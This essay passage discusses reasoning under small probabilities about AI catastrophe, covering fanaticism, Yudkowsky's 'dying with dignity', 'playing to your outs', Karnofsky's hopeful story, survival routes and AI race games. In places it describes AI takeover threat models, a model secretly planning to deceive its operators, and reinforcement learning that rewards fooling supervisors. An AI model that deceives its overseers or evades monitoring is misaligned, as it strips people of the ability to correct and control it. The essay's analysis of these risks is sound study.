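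Wilkinson admits that some readers will refuse an exchange, so he offers them another argument, about ancient Egypt. If you reject fanaticism, there is some long shot that you won't prefer to a modest sure thing, however large its prize. Now suppose you are also unsure how well life went in ancient Egypt, which neither option affects. With the right sort of uncertainty, the long shot gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given total of value in the history of the world, and a higher chance for some totals. Even quite cautious theories imply that you should then prefer it. Your choice between two charities would therefore depend on your uncertainty about Egypt, which seems absurd.

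This is a real problem for those who reject fanaticism, but fanatics may face it too. As Kosonen reports, Russell (2021) proves in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that anyone who accepts the principle behind the Egypt argument must sometimes let distant events influence a choice that doesn't affect them, provided that large enough gains in one place can always make up for losses in another.

Wilkinson also distrusts intuitions about small chances, citing evidence that many people treat a 1% risk of permanent harm from an operation as no risk at all. That is clearly a mistake, but it is weak evidence that people are wrong about chances of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Fanaticism also causes problems outside thought experiments. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, appealing to the tiny but real chance that everyday actions affect the whole future of humanity rather than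 claiming magical powers.

Ines doesn't need to settle this dispute. At one in a million, work on AI risk comes out ahead in the table even if she counts only people now alive, so the case for it doesn't depend on unlimited stakes. At one in a billion, it comes out ahead only if she also counts future generations.

### Ignoring very small chances

A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton named this Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714, according to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. Monton's main argument is that we live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet.

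Wilkinson grants that this makes sense for someone who cares about her own life. The argument is weaker for moral choices, because many people make them and outcomes for the world average out over all their decisions. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value consistently once they considered the whole series of choices.

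Nobody has found a natural place to put the threshold. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, Kosonen lists three proposals. The Comte de Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. The Marquis de Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton chose one in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably choose differently. Condorcet would ignore a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction. Monton's threshold is low enough to include every row of the table, but just high enough to exclude Bostrom's mugger.

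Discounting can also produce plainly bad choices. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who ignore a risk become indifferent between it and a much smaller one. Kosonen gives a harder case, in which a discounter ignores chances below a threshold just above 2%. One space programme offers a 3% chance that humanity lasts two billion years and a 2% chance that it lasts five billion. Another offers 4% and 1% chances of the same outcomes. The events are arranged so that the first programme never does worse than the second and sometimes does better. But a discounter who compares each programme with doing nothing ignores both chances of five billion years and picks the second programme because 4% is more than 3%.

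Someone could refine the rule to handle that case, but Kosonen finds a fault of this kind in each version she examines. These versions also have another problem, which is more directly relevant to Ines.

### When small chances add up

In Kosonen's example, with numbers added, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and 50,000 crews can each make a small sacrifice to fire one missile. Each missile has a one-in-20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If all the crews fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. But each crew's chance is below Buffon's threshold, so if they all follow his rule, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

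She concludes that discounters must consider what the whole group can achieve. They then can't dismiss AI risk by pointing out that each person's share is tiny, since the group's chance of averting disaster may be well above the threshold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of her paper asks why people should care about the group's probability when they can choose only among their own options. That is a good question for discounters, but people who maximize expected value don't need to answer it, because one crew's small chance of saving 8 billion people already justifies the cost of a missile.

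Voters face the same problem. Kosonen reports that philosophers including Derek Parfit and Shelly Kagan have defended appeals to expected benefit in such cases. Suppose your vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 50 million people. Your vote is then worth an average of $500 to the country, which is a good result for an hour spent voting.

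Julia Nefsky objects that this isn't the main reason to vote. On her view, a vote can help to elect the better candidate even if it doesn't change the result. It can help because the result is still open and depends on whether enough people vote, and nobody can be sure that enough will. Many people think about voting this way, and Kosonen suggests that the view could apply to extinction risk. However, it gives Ines a reason without a measure of its strength, so she can't use it to compare AI work with malaria nets.

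Small chances don't always add up, either. If a million people each pay Bostrom's mugger, the chance that any of them gets a miracle is barely higher than if one person pays, because the mugger either has magical powers or he doesn't. Work on AI risk is partly like this. If an alignment method can't work on a superintelligence, all 10,000 researchers using it will fail. Ines's two-point figure already accounts for this, since it includes an 80% chance that nothing helps.

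### What seat belts show

In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in 100 million, and thinks wearing a seat belt is still worthwhile. Speyer gives no source for the number, but it is useful for a rough calculation. Someone with 40 years left to live has about 1.26 billion seconds. If the belt has a one in 100 million chance of saving all of them, wearing it saves nearly 13 seconds of life on average, and fastening it takes about two.

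A discounter could reply that people choose a habit rather than deciding trip by trip. Two short trips a day for 70 years is about 51,000 trips, which brings the total chance of a serious crash to about one in 2,000. But people also act on small chances of helping others. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points to aviation, where pilots train for emergencies most of them will never face. Few passengers would call this training a Pascal's mugging, even though the paper puts the risk of a fatal crash from engine failure at no more than one in a million flights, and any one pilot's preparation averts only a small part of that risk.

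So a one-in-a-million chance isn't too small to act on, but that doesn't settle how much people will give up for it. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion of Thornley's post, a reader asks how high the chance must be to justify choosing a career, and not just wearing a seat belt. If Ines has 40 years left, a one in 500,000 chance of averting her own death is worth about 42 minutes to her, and nobody would give up five years for that. Her reason to take the job would have to come almost entirely from the other 8 billion people, and how far she should rearrange her life for them is a separate question.

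Ines can defend her refusal by saying "we will probably lose" or "my part is negligible", and neither claim implies the other. The head of an AI company might expect disaster and still have a large influence on whether it comes. A junior tester might be confident that humanity will survive and still doubt that her own work matters, as a voter in a safe seat doubts that her vote matters. If Ines's real objection is that her part is negligible, a job with more influence might change her mind.

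## Dying with dignity, playing to your outs, and betting on convenient assumptions

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, the institute he co-founded. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

In the ending Yudkowsky expected, researchers who study the inner workings of AI models find a hint that a company's newest system may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they should do, but nobody knows how to build one that wouldn't deceive them. They carry on because the hint is ambiguous, rival projects are close behind, and if the gloomy forecasts are right, nobody can do anything anyway. That last excuse is Tom's fatalism, and here it helps cause the disaster. Yudkowsky thought that even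 if the most worried companies stopped, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

People who believe this may find it hard to keep working. When survival is unlikely enough, he wrote, doubling the chance only takes it "from 0% to 0%", so he offered them a goal they could reach. He first described dignity as how humanity would look on its tombstone. He thought it better to die after someone had warned the company than with nobody having noticed, and better to have made a serious attempt at the hard problems than to have worked on easy ones. MIRI's failure was sad, he wrote, but it would have been much sadder to die wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough.

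Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits of log-odds of survival, so that people can see their progress even when the percentage hardly moves. People earn none for a noble gesture that couldn't help anyone. If he turned out to be wrong about something fundamental and the problem was easier than he thought, people who had earned many bits would be better placed to take advantage of it. He told readers not to count on this, since an engineer who is badly wrong about rockets usually gets an explosion rather than a smoother flight.

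What would look good on humanity's tombstone can differ from what improves its log-odds of survival. A company that ignores its own staff's warning may look better than one that nobody warned, but the warning improves those odds only if it had some chance of changing the company's decision.

Yudkowsky denied that "dying with dignity" meant accepting certain death instead of fighting a hopeless battle. When an imaginary reader in his post asks whether it does, he answers, "Don't be ridiculous," since acceptance wouldn't raise the log-odds of survival. He admitted that he was trying less hard than he had when survival looked about 50% likely and he thought effort mattered most. He had worn himself out in those years and felt he could now be kinder to himself. But he still thought people would die with a little more dignity if they fought a little longer.

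The imaginary reader's last question is whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. He had just explained that he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for readers who might react badly. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), reported hearing him say nearly all of it on other days, and pointed to conversations from late 2021 in which he had used the same phrase. Ladish thought the official announcement might be a joke but most of the content was serious. That seems right, although Yudkowsky later campaigned publicly, so he didn't stay as dismissive of politics as he sounds in the post.

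### Playing to your outs

Ladish, who went on to lead Palisade Research, replied within days. He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very probably doomed and that people should maximize the log-odds of survival, but he objected to the name "dying with dignity." When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. It made him picture someone peaceful who had stopped fighting, and he found that depressing.

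He proposed "playing to your outs", a phrase that his friend Eli Rose knew from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player's outs are the unlikely events that would still let him win. Suppose your opponent has six points of life left and will finish you off in two turns. You hold a spell that does three points of damage. You could kill one of his creatures with it, which would delay your defeat, or cast it at your opponent and hope to draw another copy next turn. Killing the creature almost always loses. Casting the spell at your opponent looks reckless, but it wins 10% of the time if four of the 40 cards left in your deck are copies.

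Ladish called playing to your outs "identical" to Yudkowsky's strategy except in mindset. A good player knows she'll probably lose, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish was very confident that the phrase "dying with dignity" was bad for him. He was only somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" would help people like him, and he wasn't sure it would suit everyone. He also cited a conversation with a leading alignment researcher, whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

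In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe Collman objected that a card player can work out her outs, but people facing AI can't. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and people may have thought of only a small share of the outs that exist. Someone who plays hard for the outs she knows could ruin others she never noticed. Another reader added that one possible out is that the next few turns go less badly than expected. In that case, ordinary sensible play is better than a gamble, because it leaves you in a stronger position.

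Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard. He said he didn't know of any and was working on things that an out would probably require. But not knowing of any outs changes the advice a lot. The Magic player casts her spell because she has counted her deck, and someone who hasn't identified an out has no reason yet to gamble on one.

Another commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without any shared leadership, and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". A card player avoids this problem because she makes every move herself. Counting bits of log-odds doesn't solve it, since two people can each sincerely claim a bit for projects that undo each other. They would need to talk and sometimes defer to each other.

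The card game also leaves out what you might sacrifice to win. In Magic, the worst possible win is better than the best possible loss, so a player should do whatever gives her the highest chance of winning. One reader noted that life is different. A drastic measure might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by two percentage points, but might not be if it improved them by only 0.02 points. "Play to your outs" is advice to find your best chance, and it gives you no reason to ask whether that chance is good enough to justify the sacrifice, which is what Ines asked about her five years.

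Some readers preferred Yudkowsky's phrase. One argued that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when they can't tell which is more likely to prevent disaster, just as a programmer can tidy code without knowing where the bugs are. Another thought that people who had faced the likelihood of death early would be steadier if a real opportunity came late. These are reasonable guesses about psychology, but nobody in the discussion had data, and the two phrases might suit different people.

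### Success without dignity

Yudkowsky and Ladish both write as if humanity has to handle AI unusually well to survive. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, disagreed in 2023, calling his view "success without dignity". He estimated a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the community working on existential risk stopped growing and had no surprising insights.

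His hopeful story has two stages. First, companies build AI systems about as capable as people. He thinks making those systems safe could be cheap and easy, though it could also be very hard. Companies could train some AI systems to make the strongest case they can that other systems are dangerous. They could also deliberately provoke bad behaviour in their own models and then train it away. They might do much of this for commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits. If these measures work well enough, safe systems will greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

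In the second stage, people have to keep it that way as more capable systems arrive. The safe systems could help them find a lasting method of alignment, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. These systems might also find and close the security holes that a hostile system would need.

Karnofsky expects all this to look terrible from close up, with imperfect safeguards, rules that companies can evade and reckless people in important jobs. He thinks most successful projects look like that, and mentions the eradication of smallpox. A bed net with gaping holes may still keep out a mosquito that carries disease. But he chose smallpox because people did eradicate it, so the example shows that sloppy efforts can succeed, not how often they do.

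Karnofsky lists three common reasons to think his story is hopeless. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before they have safe systems to help them. Even human-level AI might have ambitious aims that conflict with ours. Or a few hostile systems might be able to cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He judges each of these less than 50% likely. That is compatible with considerable pessimism, because if each independently had a 40% chance of being true, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was. He was arguing against near-certainty of doom, not claiming that humanity would probably be fine.

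The account of AI training in Karnofsky's story is out of date. When he wrote it, companies made their best models mostly by pretraining, with tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for what it does. He found this mildly reassuring, because a model that gets few rewards, from people who can check its work, has few chances to gain by fooling them. Companies have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, including on long tasks where the reward depends on the result. Karnofsky had guessed that training would move in that direction and thought safe systems would remain possible. But he had also named rewards for long, unsupervised work as a source of danger, so by his own account the outlook on this point is worse than it was.

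Karnofsky's view supports different work from Yudkowsky's. If survival needs a miracle, perhaps only buying time and finding brilliant researchers are worthwhile. But if luck might be enough, almost any improvement could raise the odds, including better security, a good reputation with regulators and clear explanations to the public. Karnofsky suspects that some researchers like the miracle view because it excuses them from the unpleasant parts of that work. He may be right about their motives, but the miracle view could still be true.

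### "We're dead unless X, so assume X"

Ladish and Yudkowsky both warn against a tempting way of reasoning about outs. Someone proposes a plan that works only if a doubtful assumption is true, such as that AI progress will stall for a decade or that a company will share its best model with the people trying to control it. When critics say the assumption is unlikely, the planner answers that everyone dies anyway if it's false, so he may as well assume it's true.

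He has an argument from expected utility. Call the assumption *X* and its probability *q*. The expected value of an action is

*q* × (its value if *X* is true) + (1 − *q*) × (its value if *X* is false).

If everyone dies when *X* is false, no matter what anyone does, the second part is the same for every action. The best action is then the one that is best if *X* is true. As long as *q* isn't zero, its size doesn't affect the ranking, so the planner seems entitled to ignore how unlikely his assumption is.

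The algebra is correct, but the second part is rarely the same for every action. If Ines gives up five years with her family for the plan, she also loses those years in the worlds where *X* is false. To decide whether that's worth it, she needs to know *q*.

The plan may also do harm when *X* is false. Suppose *X* has a 5% chance, and that if it is true, a risky scheme would give humanity a 50% chance of survival. The planner thinks the scheme raises the chance of survival from nothing to 2.5%. But he has missed some outs, and without his scheme humanity would have a 4% chance whether or not *X* is true. If the scheme's side effects cut that to 1% when *X* is false, then the chance of survival with the scheme is

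0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.45%.

So the planner has made things worse. These numbers illustrate Collman's objection. "We're dead unless *X*" is a strong claim about every possible way to survive, and the planner may have made it only because he couldn't think of another one.

Yudkowsky similarly expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept paying attention to the real situation until something unexpectedly went their way, and were ready to use it. He says that good surprises do happen, but that the particular one a person is hoping for is much less likely, and that people who have committed themselves to it have stopped looking for others.

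He also observes that people don't stop at one assumption. They meet a second unpleasant fact, say again that they're doomed if it's true, and set that aside as well. If the argument ever justified risking everything on an unlikely assumption, he says, a person could use it exactly once. Suppose a planner makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true. The first leaves him planning for 20% of the possible futures, the second for 4%, the third for 0.8%, the fourth for 0.16% and the fifth for 0.03%, or one in about 3,000. He never did anything that felt worse than taking a one-in-five chance. (If the assumptions tend to be true together, the final figure is higher, but it can't exceed 20%.)

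Yudkowsky adds that plans in an untested field do worse than expected. He says a plan that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance really has none. The second claim is too strong if taken literally, and he gives no data on how far to lower such estimates.

A small exercise offers some support for the direction. Raemon, who runs workshops on planning, describes it in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024). He gave three junior alignment researchers levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* and asked them to write a complete plan before making a move. Each said the level seemed impossible unless some doubtful guess about the rules was true, then gave that guess about a 70% chance. The plans failed, and they repeated the process with new guesses. They made nine predictions in all, eight at around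 70% and one at 60%, and all nine were wrong. If those figures had been accurate and the guesses independent, all nine would fail about once in 38,000 tries.

Testing three people on a puzzle can't show how researchers reason about AI in general. A later group, with more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had predicted failing. *Baba Is You* is also deliberately counterintuitive, which makes wrong guesses more likely than in ordinary research.

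In one respect, though, the players had a better excuse than someone planning for AI, because they knew that the designer had made each level solvable. If a level has a solution and you are sure that it needs a certain rule, you can conclude that the rule is true. Their mistake was being sure that they had considered every other route. Alignment isn't guaranteed to have a solution, so even if it's impossible unless *X* is true, *X* might be false.

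It is still reasonable to focus on the futures in which effort helps. After an earthquake, a rescue team digs under the staircase because anyone still alive is most likely to be there. The team doesn't have to believe that somebody is alive, and it shouldn't tell the family that somebody is. Similarly, Marta's tests are useful only if companies hold back models that fail them, so she loses nothing by designing the tests for companies that will. But when she decides whether to keep the job, or whether to tell a parliamentary committee that testing is enough, she has to use her honest estimate of what companies will do. She should also keep checking what they do, and do something else if they start releasing models that failed.

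Ladish defends working on one necessary step of a larger plan, even if the other steps will probably fail. This can be sound, as long as the person doing it remembers the other steps. If the plan has five independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success, doubling the chance of one raises the chance of survival from about 0.03% to 0.06%. Someone who implicitly assumes that the other four will succeed thinks she has raised it from 20% to 40%, and so overestimates her effect by a factor of 625. She might do the same research as someone who doesn't make this mistake, and it might be the best research available to either of them, but she is likely to make much bigger sacrifices for it.

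### A map of the outs

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues list humanity's outs by asking how it could still be around, with its autonomy intact, in a few thousand years. They find problems with all four main routes to survival and argue that each calls for different work.

| Way to survive | Why it may fail | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI never becomes powerful enough, because the science is too hard | Fast progress, heavy investment, and AI that improves AI; millions of human-level systems might be dangerous enough | Reducing lesser harms, such as misinformation |
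| People ban dangerous research | Governments don't agree on the danger, AI is profitable, and each country fears its rivals | Monitoring chips; using accidents to win support for a ban |
| Powerful AI has goals that let humanity live | AI may compete with people for resources and control, and today's methods of alignment are weak | Alignment research; treating AI systems as partners |
| People detect and disable hostile AI | Every safeguard relies on fallible people or devices, and small risks add up over time | Better monitoring and shutdown tools; preventing accidents |

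The third route requires only that a powerful AI have no interest in destroying people. It wouldn't need good values, and it might prefer mathematics or space travel. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last, because if an indifferent AI left for space, companies would go back to work on one they could use.

The table also makes the worry about a hundred people at cross-purposes more concrete. Cappelen and colleagues give an example much like the climber's, in which safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed and companies keep building. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and kills everyone. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research in time. So someone betting on oversight wants to prevent accidents, while someone betting on a ban has a reason to want a few. They may also disagree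 about law. The first would want companies to get a licence before releasing a product, and the second might prefer to let them release it and make them pay for any damage.

Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let disasters happen. Preventing an accident certainly saves lives and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to use the accidents and near misses that happen anyway. Even that might not work, because disasters don't reliably lead to bans. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more persuasive if an AI clearly caused it and a small fix couldn't have prevented it. Very large accidents would persuade more people than small ones, but they're less likely, and the largest would leave no survivors.

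They acknowledge that the list is incomplete. Hostile AI systems might also keep one another in check, people might merge with machines, or AI might happen to fail every time it tries to destroy us. Nobody could plan around that last possibility, which would require repeated luck over thousands of years.

People can also use the list to check their own p(doom). Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the chances that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each route has a 5% to 25% chance of working, the chance of doom is between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which would require a 30% chance for each route.) They use the method to argue against optimists, who have to be very confident in some of the routes to bring the risk near zero.

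It creates a difficulty for extreme pessimists as well. If there are four equally likely routes to survival, a person who puts doom at 95% must give each about a 1.3% chance, and one who puts it at 99% must give each about 0.25%. That is a lot of confidence about four different subjects, including physics, diplomacy and the motives of machines that don't exist yet. A pessimist can reply that the routes would tend to fail together, for instance because of competition between companies. But she should be able to explain how, and someone who has only studied alignment may not have considered the politics closely enough to be 98% sure that the political route will fail.

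### Why desperation doesn't license extreme acts

Yudkowsky and Ladish both reject the idea that if everyone is about to die, lying, violence and reckless schemes can hardly make things worse. They foresaw that some readers would draw this dangerous conclusion from poor odds.

Yudkowsky's imaginary reader suggests exaggerating how much hope there is, to keep people calm and attract money. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from their words, and they couldn't coordinate even among themselves. If a real opportunity appeared, they'd have to persuade the people they had deceived to believe them. Cappelen and colleagues mention, but don't recommend, the possibility that people who want a ban could fake an AI accident. The same objection applies, because if anyone exposed the fake, governments would have a reason to doubt the next real accident.

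Yudkowsky thinks people reach bad conclusions here because they count only the obvious consequences. For example, someone who judges actions by their outcomes might favour robbing a bank to give the money to the poor if they overlook the loss of trust, the damage to the cause's reputation, and the effects of people with other causes copying the robber. He advises anyone who doesn't naturally see those effects to stop calculating and rely on ordinary moral judgement.

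He also argues from his pessimism that extreme acts wouldn't save the world in real life, so he has no reason to commit them. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. Unusually, his grim forecast makes drastic action less tempting. But the argument works only for people who expect such acts to fail. A more hopeful planner could answer that a 1% chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 80 million lives in expectation, and that few crimes are bad enough to outweigh that.

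But his 1% deserves very little trust. He probably reached it as the puzzle players did, by starting from the thought that nothing else would work. The harm to his victims is close to certain, while the benefit depends on a chain of guesses about how companies and governments would react when frightened. They might well treat everyone who worries about AI as a threat, which would damage several of the outs in the table. He may also be one of many people making such estimates. If a thousand people each consider a drastic act and only the most overconfident go ahead, most of the acts that happen will be bad, even if the average person judges well.

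Ladish says that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs doesn't justify carrying out bad plans. He was a little frustrated at having to add this, and compared it to advising people to stand up to bullies and then having to tell them not to commit murder. A reader objected that a desperate person needs only one plan, so what matters is whether the plans most likely to succeed are violent, not whether most violent plans would fail.

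That objection is fair, and it shows why the case against such schemes shouldn't depend only on whether they would work. Many people would say that a small chance of success, however large the benefit, doesn't entitle anyone to kill or defraud people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who holds that view can reject each new scheme without having to win an argument about its odds.

In the same discussion, Collman pointed out that it's much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. A slogan could therefore inspire many good projects and still do harm overall if it pushed a few people towards dangerous ones. Ladish accepted the concern, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example is not very comforting, because the cult bungled much of what it tried but still killed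 more than a dozen people in its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

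## Whether slowing or stopping AI is a lost cause

Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on dangerous research as one of four ways humanity could survive. Some people call a ban pointless because they believe someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. That belief turns MIRI's slogan into fatalism, and it is a claim about politics that they may never have examined.

People use the claim to support opposite conclusions. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe but assume others would go on if they quit, "so they all think they might as well keep going". For them it is a reason to give up on stopping. Governments and companies use it as a reason to hurry. The US Department of Energy announced that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", in a post quoted by Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

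People who think advanced AI is inevitable may give up or race to build it first, but these responses depend on different beliefs about what happens afterwards. A researcher who gives up thinks that quitting his job would change nothing. A government that races thinks it matters a great deal who gets there first, so it considers it inevitable only that someone will build it. An employee who argues that careful people should build AI because it will happen anyway still has to show that they would build something safer.

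The claim also draws a conclusion about all developers together from what is true of each one alone. If five companies could build superintelligence and one of them stopped, the other four might well carry on, but we can't infer from this what would happen if a law stopped all five. Even a company that stops alone may delay superintelligence. If it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could be up to six months, though less if its staff go to work for the rival.

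### The race as a game

The usual argument for hurrying is that both sides would be safer if both slowed down, but slowing down alone is too risky for either. Katja Grace (2022) tests this with three small games in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In each, two developers start with ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. If only one of them builds, it takes everything the other has.

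The first game has no other rules. In the second, everyone loses everything if anyone builds the AI. In the third, if anyone builds it, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything, and otherwise the first game's rules apply. The table shows the results for developer A.

| What happens | Arms race | Certain doom | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
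| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, A does better by building, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is what people usually mean by a race. If doom is certain, A does better by not building, even if B builds. If the chance of doom is 50%, A should do the same as B, whether that is building or stopping.

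So the argument for racing holds only if winning is worth the risk. With Grace's payoffs, a developer should always build if it thinks the chance of doom is below 45%, do whatever its rival does between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%. Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up. One of them favours racing, because it makes extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. A developer who accepted Hubinger's 10% chance of doom would then prefer to stop if its rival also stopped.

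The argument also holds only if the two sides do not share that fear. If B thinks the risk is 1%, B builds. A may think the risk is 50% and want to end the race, but A builds too because B is building anyway. The exception is when racing makes the technology more dangerous, for example because both sides cut corners. With a 10% risk and extinction counted as a loss of 100 units, A should stay out even while B builds if joining would raise the chance of extinction by more than eight percentage points.

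It also requires that neither side can check on the other. When both would rather stop together, as in the 50% column, inspectors who can confirm that the other side has stopped may be enough. In the arms-race column, A gains by building even when it can see that B has stopped, so the two sides would also need penalties for cheating, or a long series of rounds in which cheating now means losing the other's cooperation later.

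Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks repeated rounds like these kept the Cold War stable, but that AI is changing too fast for the same to happen. He prefers to compare the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and crash unless one swerves. This captures the danger of a disaster that neither side chose. But AI is worse than Chicken in one respect, because either driver can prevent the crash by swerving, while a developer who stops can't protect anyone from a rival who keeps going.

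Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each developer divides its effort between capability and safety. In one of her examples, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and putting all of yours into it would cut your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Even under these conditions, which seem to favor racing, your best choice in the model is to work only on safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer, and this is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace doesn't think much of the model, but she considers it an improvement on the intuition that a rival's speed always justifies your own.

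Grace's friends replied that if there is even a small chance of survival, and your side would use the power better, then the whole future depends on who wins. She doubts that foreign values are much worse than local ones, but concedes that a rival might permanently impose a badly thought-out version of its values. People who fear that more than extinction have a reason to race that better inspection wouldn't remove.

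### Restraint is fairly common

Grace found the people she knew oddly inconsistent in their ambition. They had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which everyone agreed was extremely hard. When that went badly and someone suggested not building the dangerous kind, they called the idea unrealistic because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace had no strong view on which efforts to slow AI were worthwhile, but her first guess was that some probably were, and she thought people should at least work through the question before rejecting it.

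She used "slowing down" to mean several things, including moving money and researchers to safer projects, and halting one kind of work until people are confident it is safe. Societies often do this, even with valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She says US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Early genetic engineering researchers stopped some of their own experiments until they had agreed on rules. Countries have mostly avoided editing human embryos, though no treaty required them to, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited embryos.

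The list shows that profitable technologies can be stopped, but it is weaker evidence that superintelligence can be. None of those technologies, except perhaps some of the weapons, seemed likely to give its owner a lasting advantage over every other country, and Grace wonders whether countries gave up the weapons because they weren't much use. She also didn't count the cases where people tried to restrain a technology and failed.

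Her best point may be her suspicion that people treat any force above zero as unlimited, so that they count a temporary delay as no delay and a law that would miss one project as worthless. One objection on her list is that slowing AI is futile because everyone will die a few years later anyway, but even if they do, a one-year delay gives 8 billion people another year of life.

If AI would cure diseases, delaying it would also mean more deaths. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, an assumption that strongly favors his argument. About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75% of those now alive. A year's delay would still save more people now alive than it lost if it cut the chance of doom by more than 0.75 percentage points.

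Technological determinism is the idea that technology arrives and society can only adapt to it. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, objects that this idea hides the people who make the decisions and makes their choices look inevitable. In a UK survey by her institute at King's College London, 70% of people said that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. She thinks this sense of powerlessness feeds resentment of the technology companies. In response, she points to what people can do together, such as suing over copyright, marching against data centres and writing to their MPs.

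Devlin is right that people choose to build AI, but the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma also make choices, and they still reach an outcome neither wanted. Her examples are also mostly about how companies use AI and where they put their buildings. A campaign can win on all these issues without affecting AI research, though it could still slow the research indirectly, because the largest training runs need very large data centres, which require approval.

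### The nuclear precedent

Nine days after Coxon resigned, the New York Times published an editorial titled "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again." It cited the control of nuclear weapons as evidence that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to".

Sasha Mudd replied in Prospect that the words "once it decides to" leave out the hardest part, which is that people have to recognise the danger is real before a society can decide to restrain a promising technology. She borrows the idea of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine from Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima. People may know that something could kill everyone and still not feel it. Losing control of a superintelligence is more abstract than nuclear war, which people can picture as a mushroom cloud. The rewards of AI are much easier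 to imagine, which helps to explain why some of the people building it think it is brave to press on.

Her objection has force because the world learned to fear the bomb by seeing it used, whereas nobody will be left to learn from the first uncontrolled superintelligence if it kills everyone. But she doesn't claim that people can't recognise a danger in advance, and some physicists did so with nuclear weapons. Before anyone had built a bomb, Leo Szilárd and others kept some of their results out of the journals so that Germany couldn't use them. Grace mentions this as a model for AI research.

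The record after the war is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed that the United Nations should control nuclear resources, according to CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*. The plan failed, and a stable peace between the nuclear powers took decades. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. That month the New York Times warned of "a dangerous new nuclear age", according to AlterNet's *NYT raises red flag on 'dangerous new nuclear age'*. The Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

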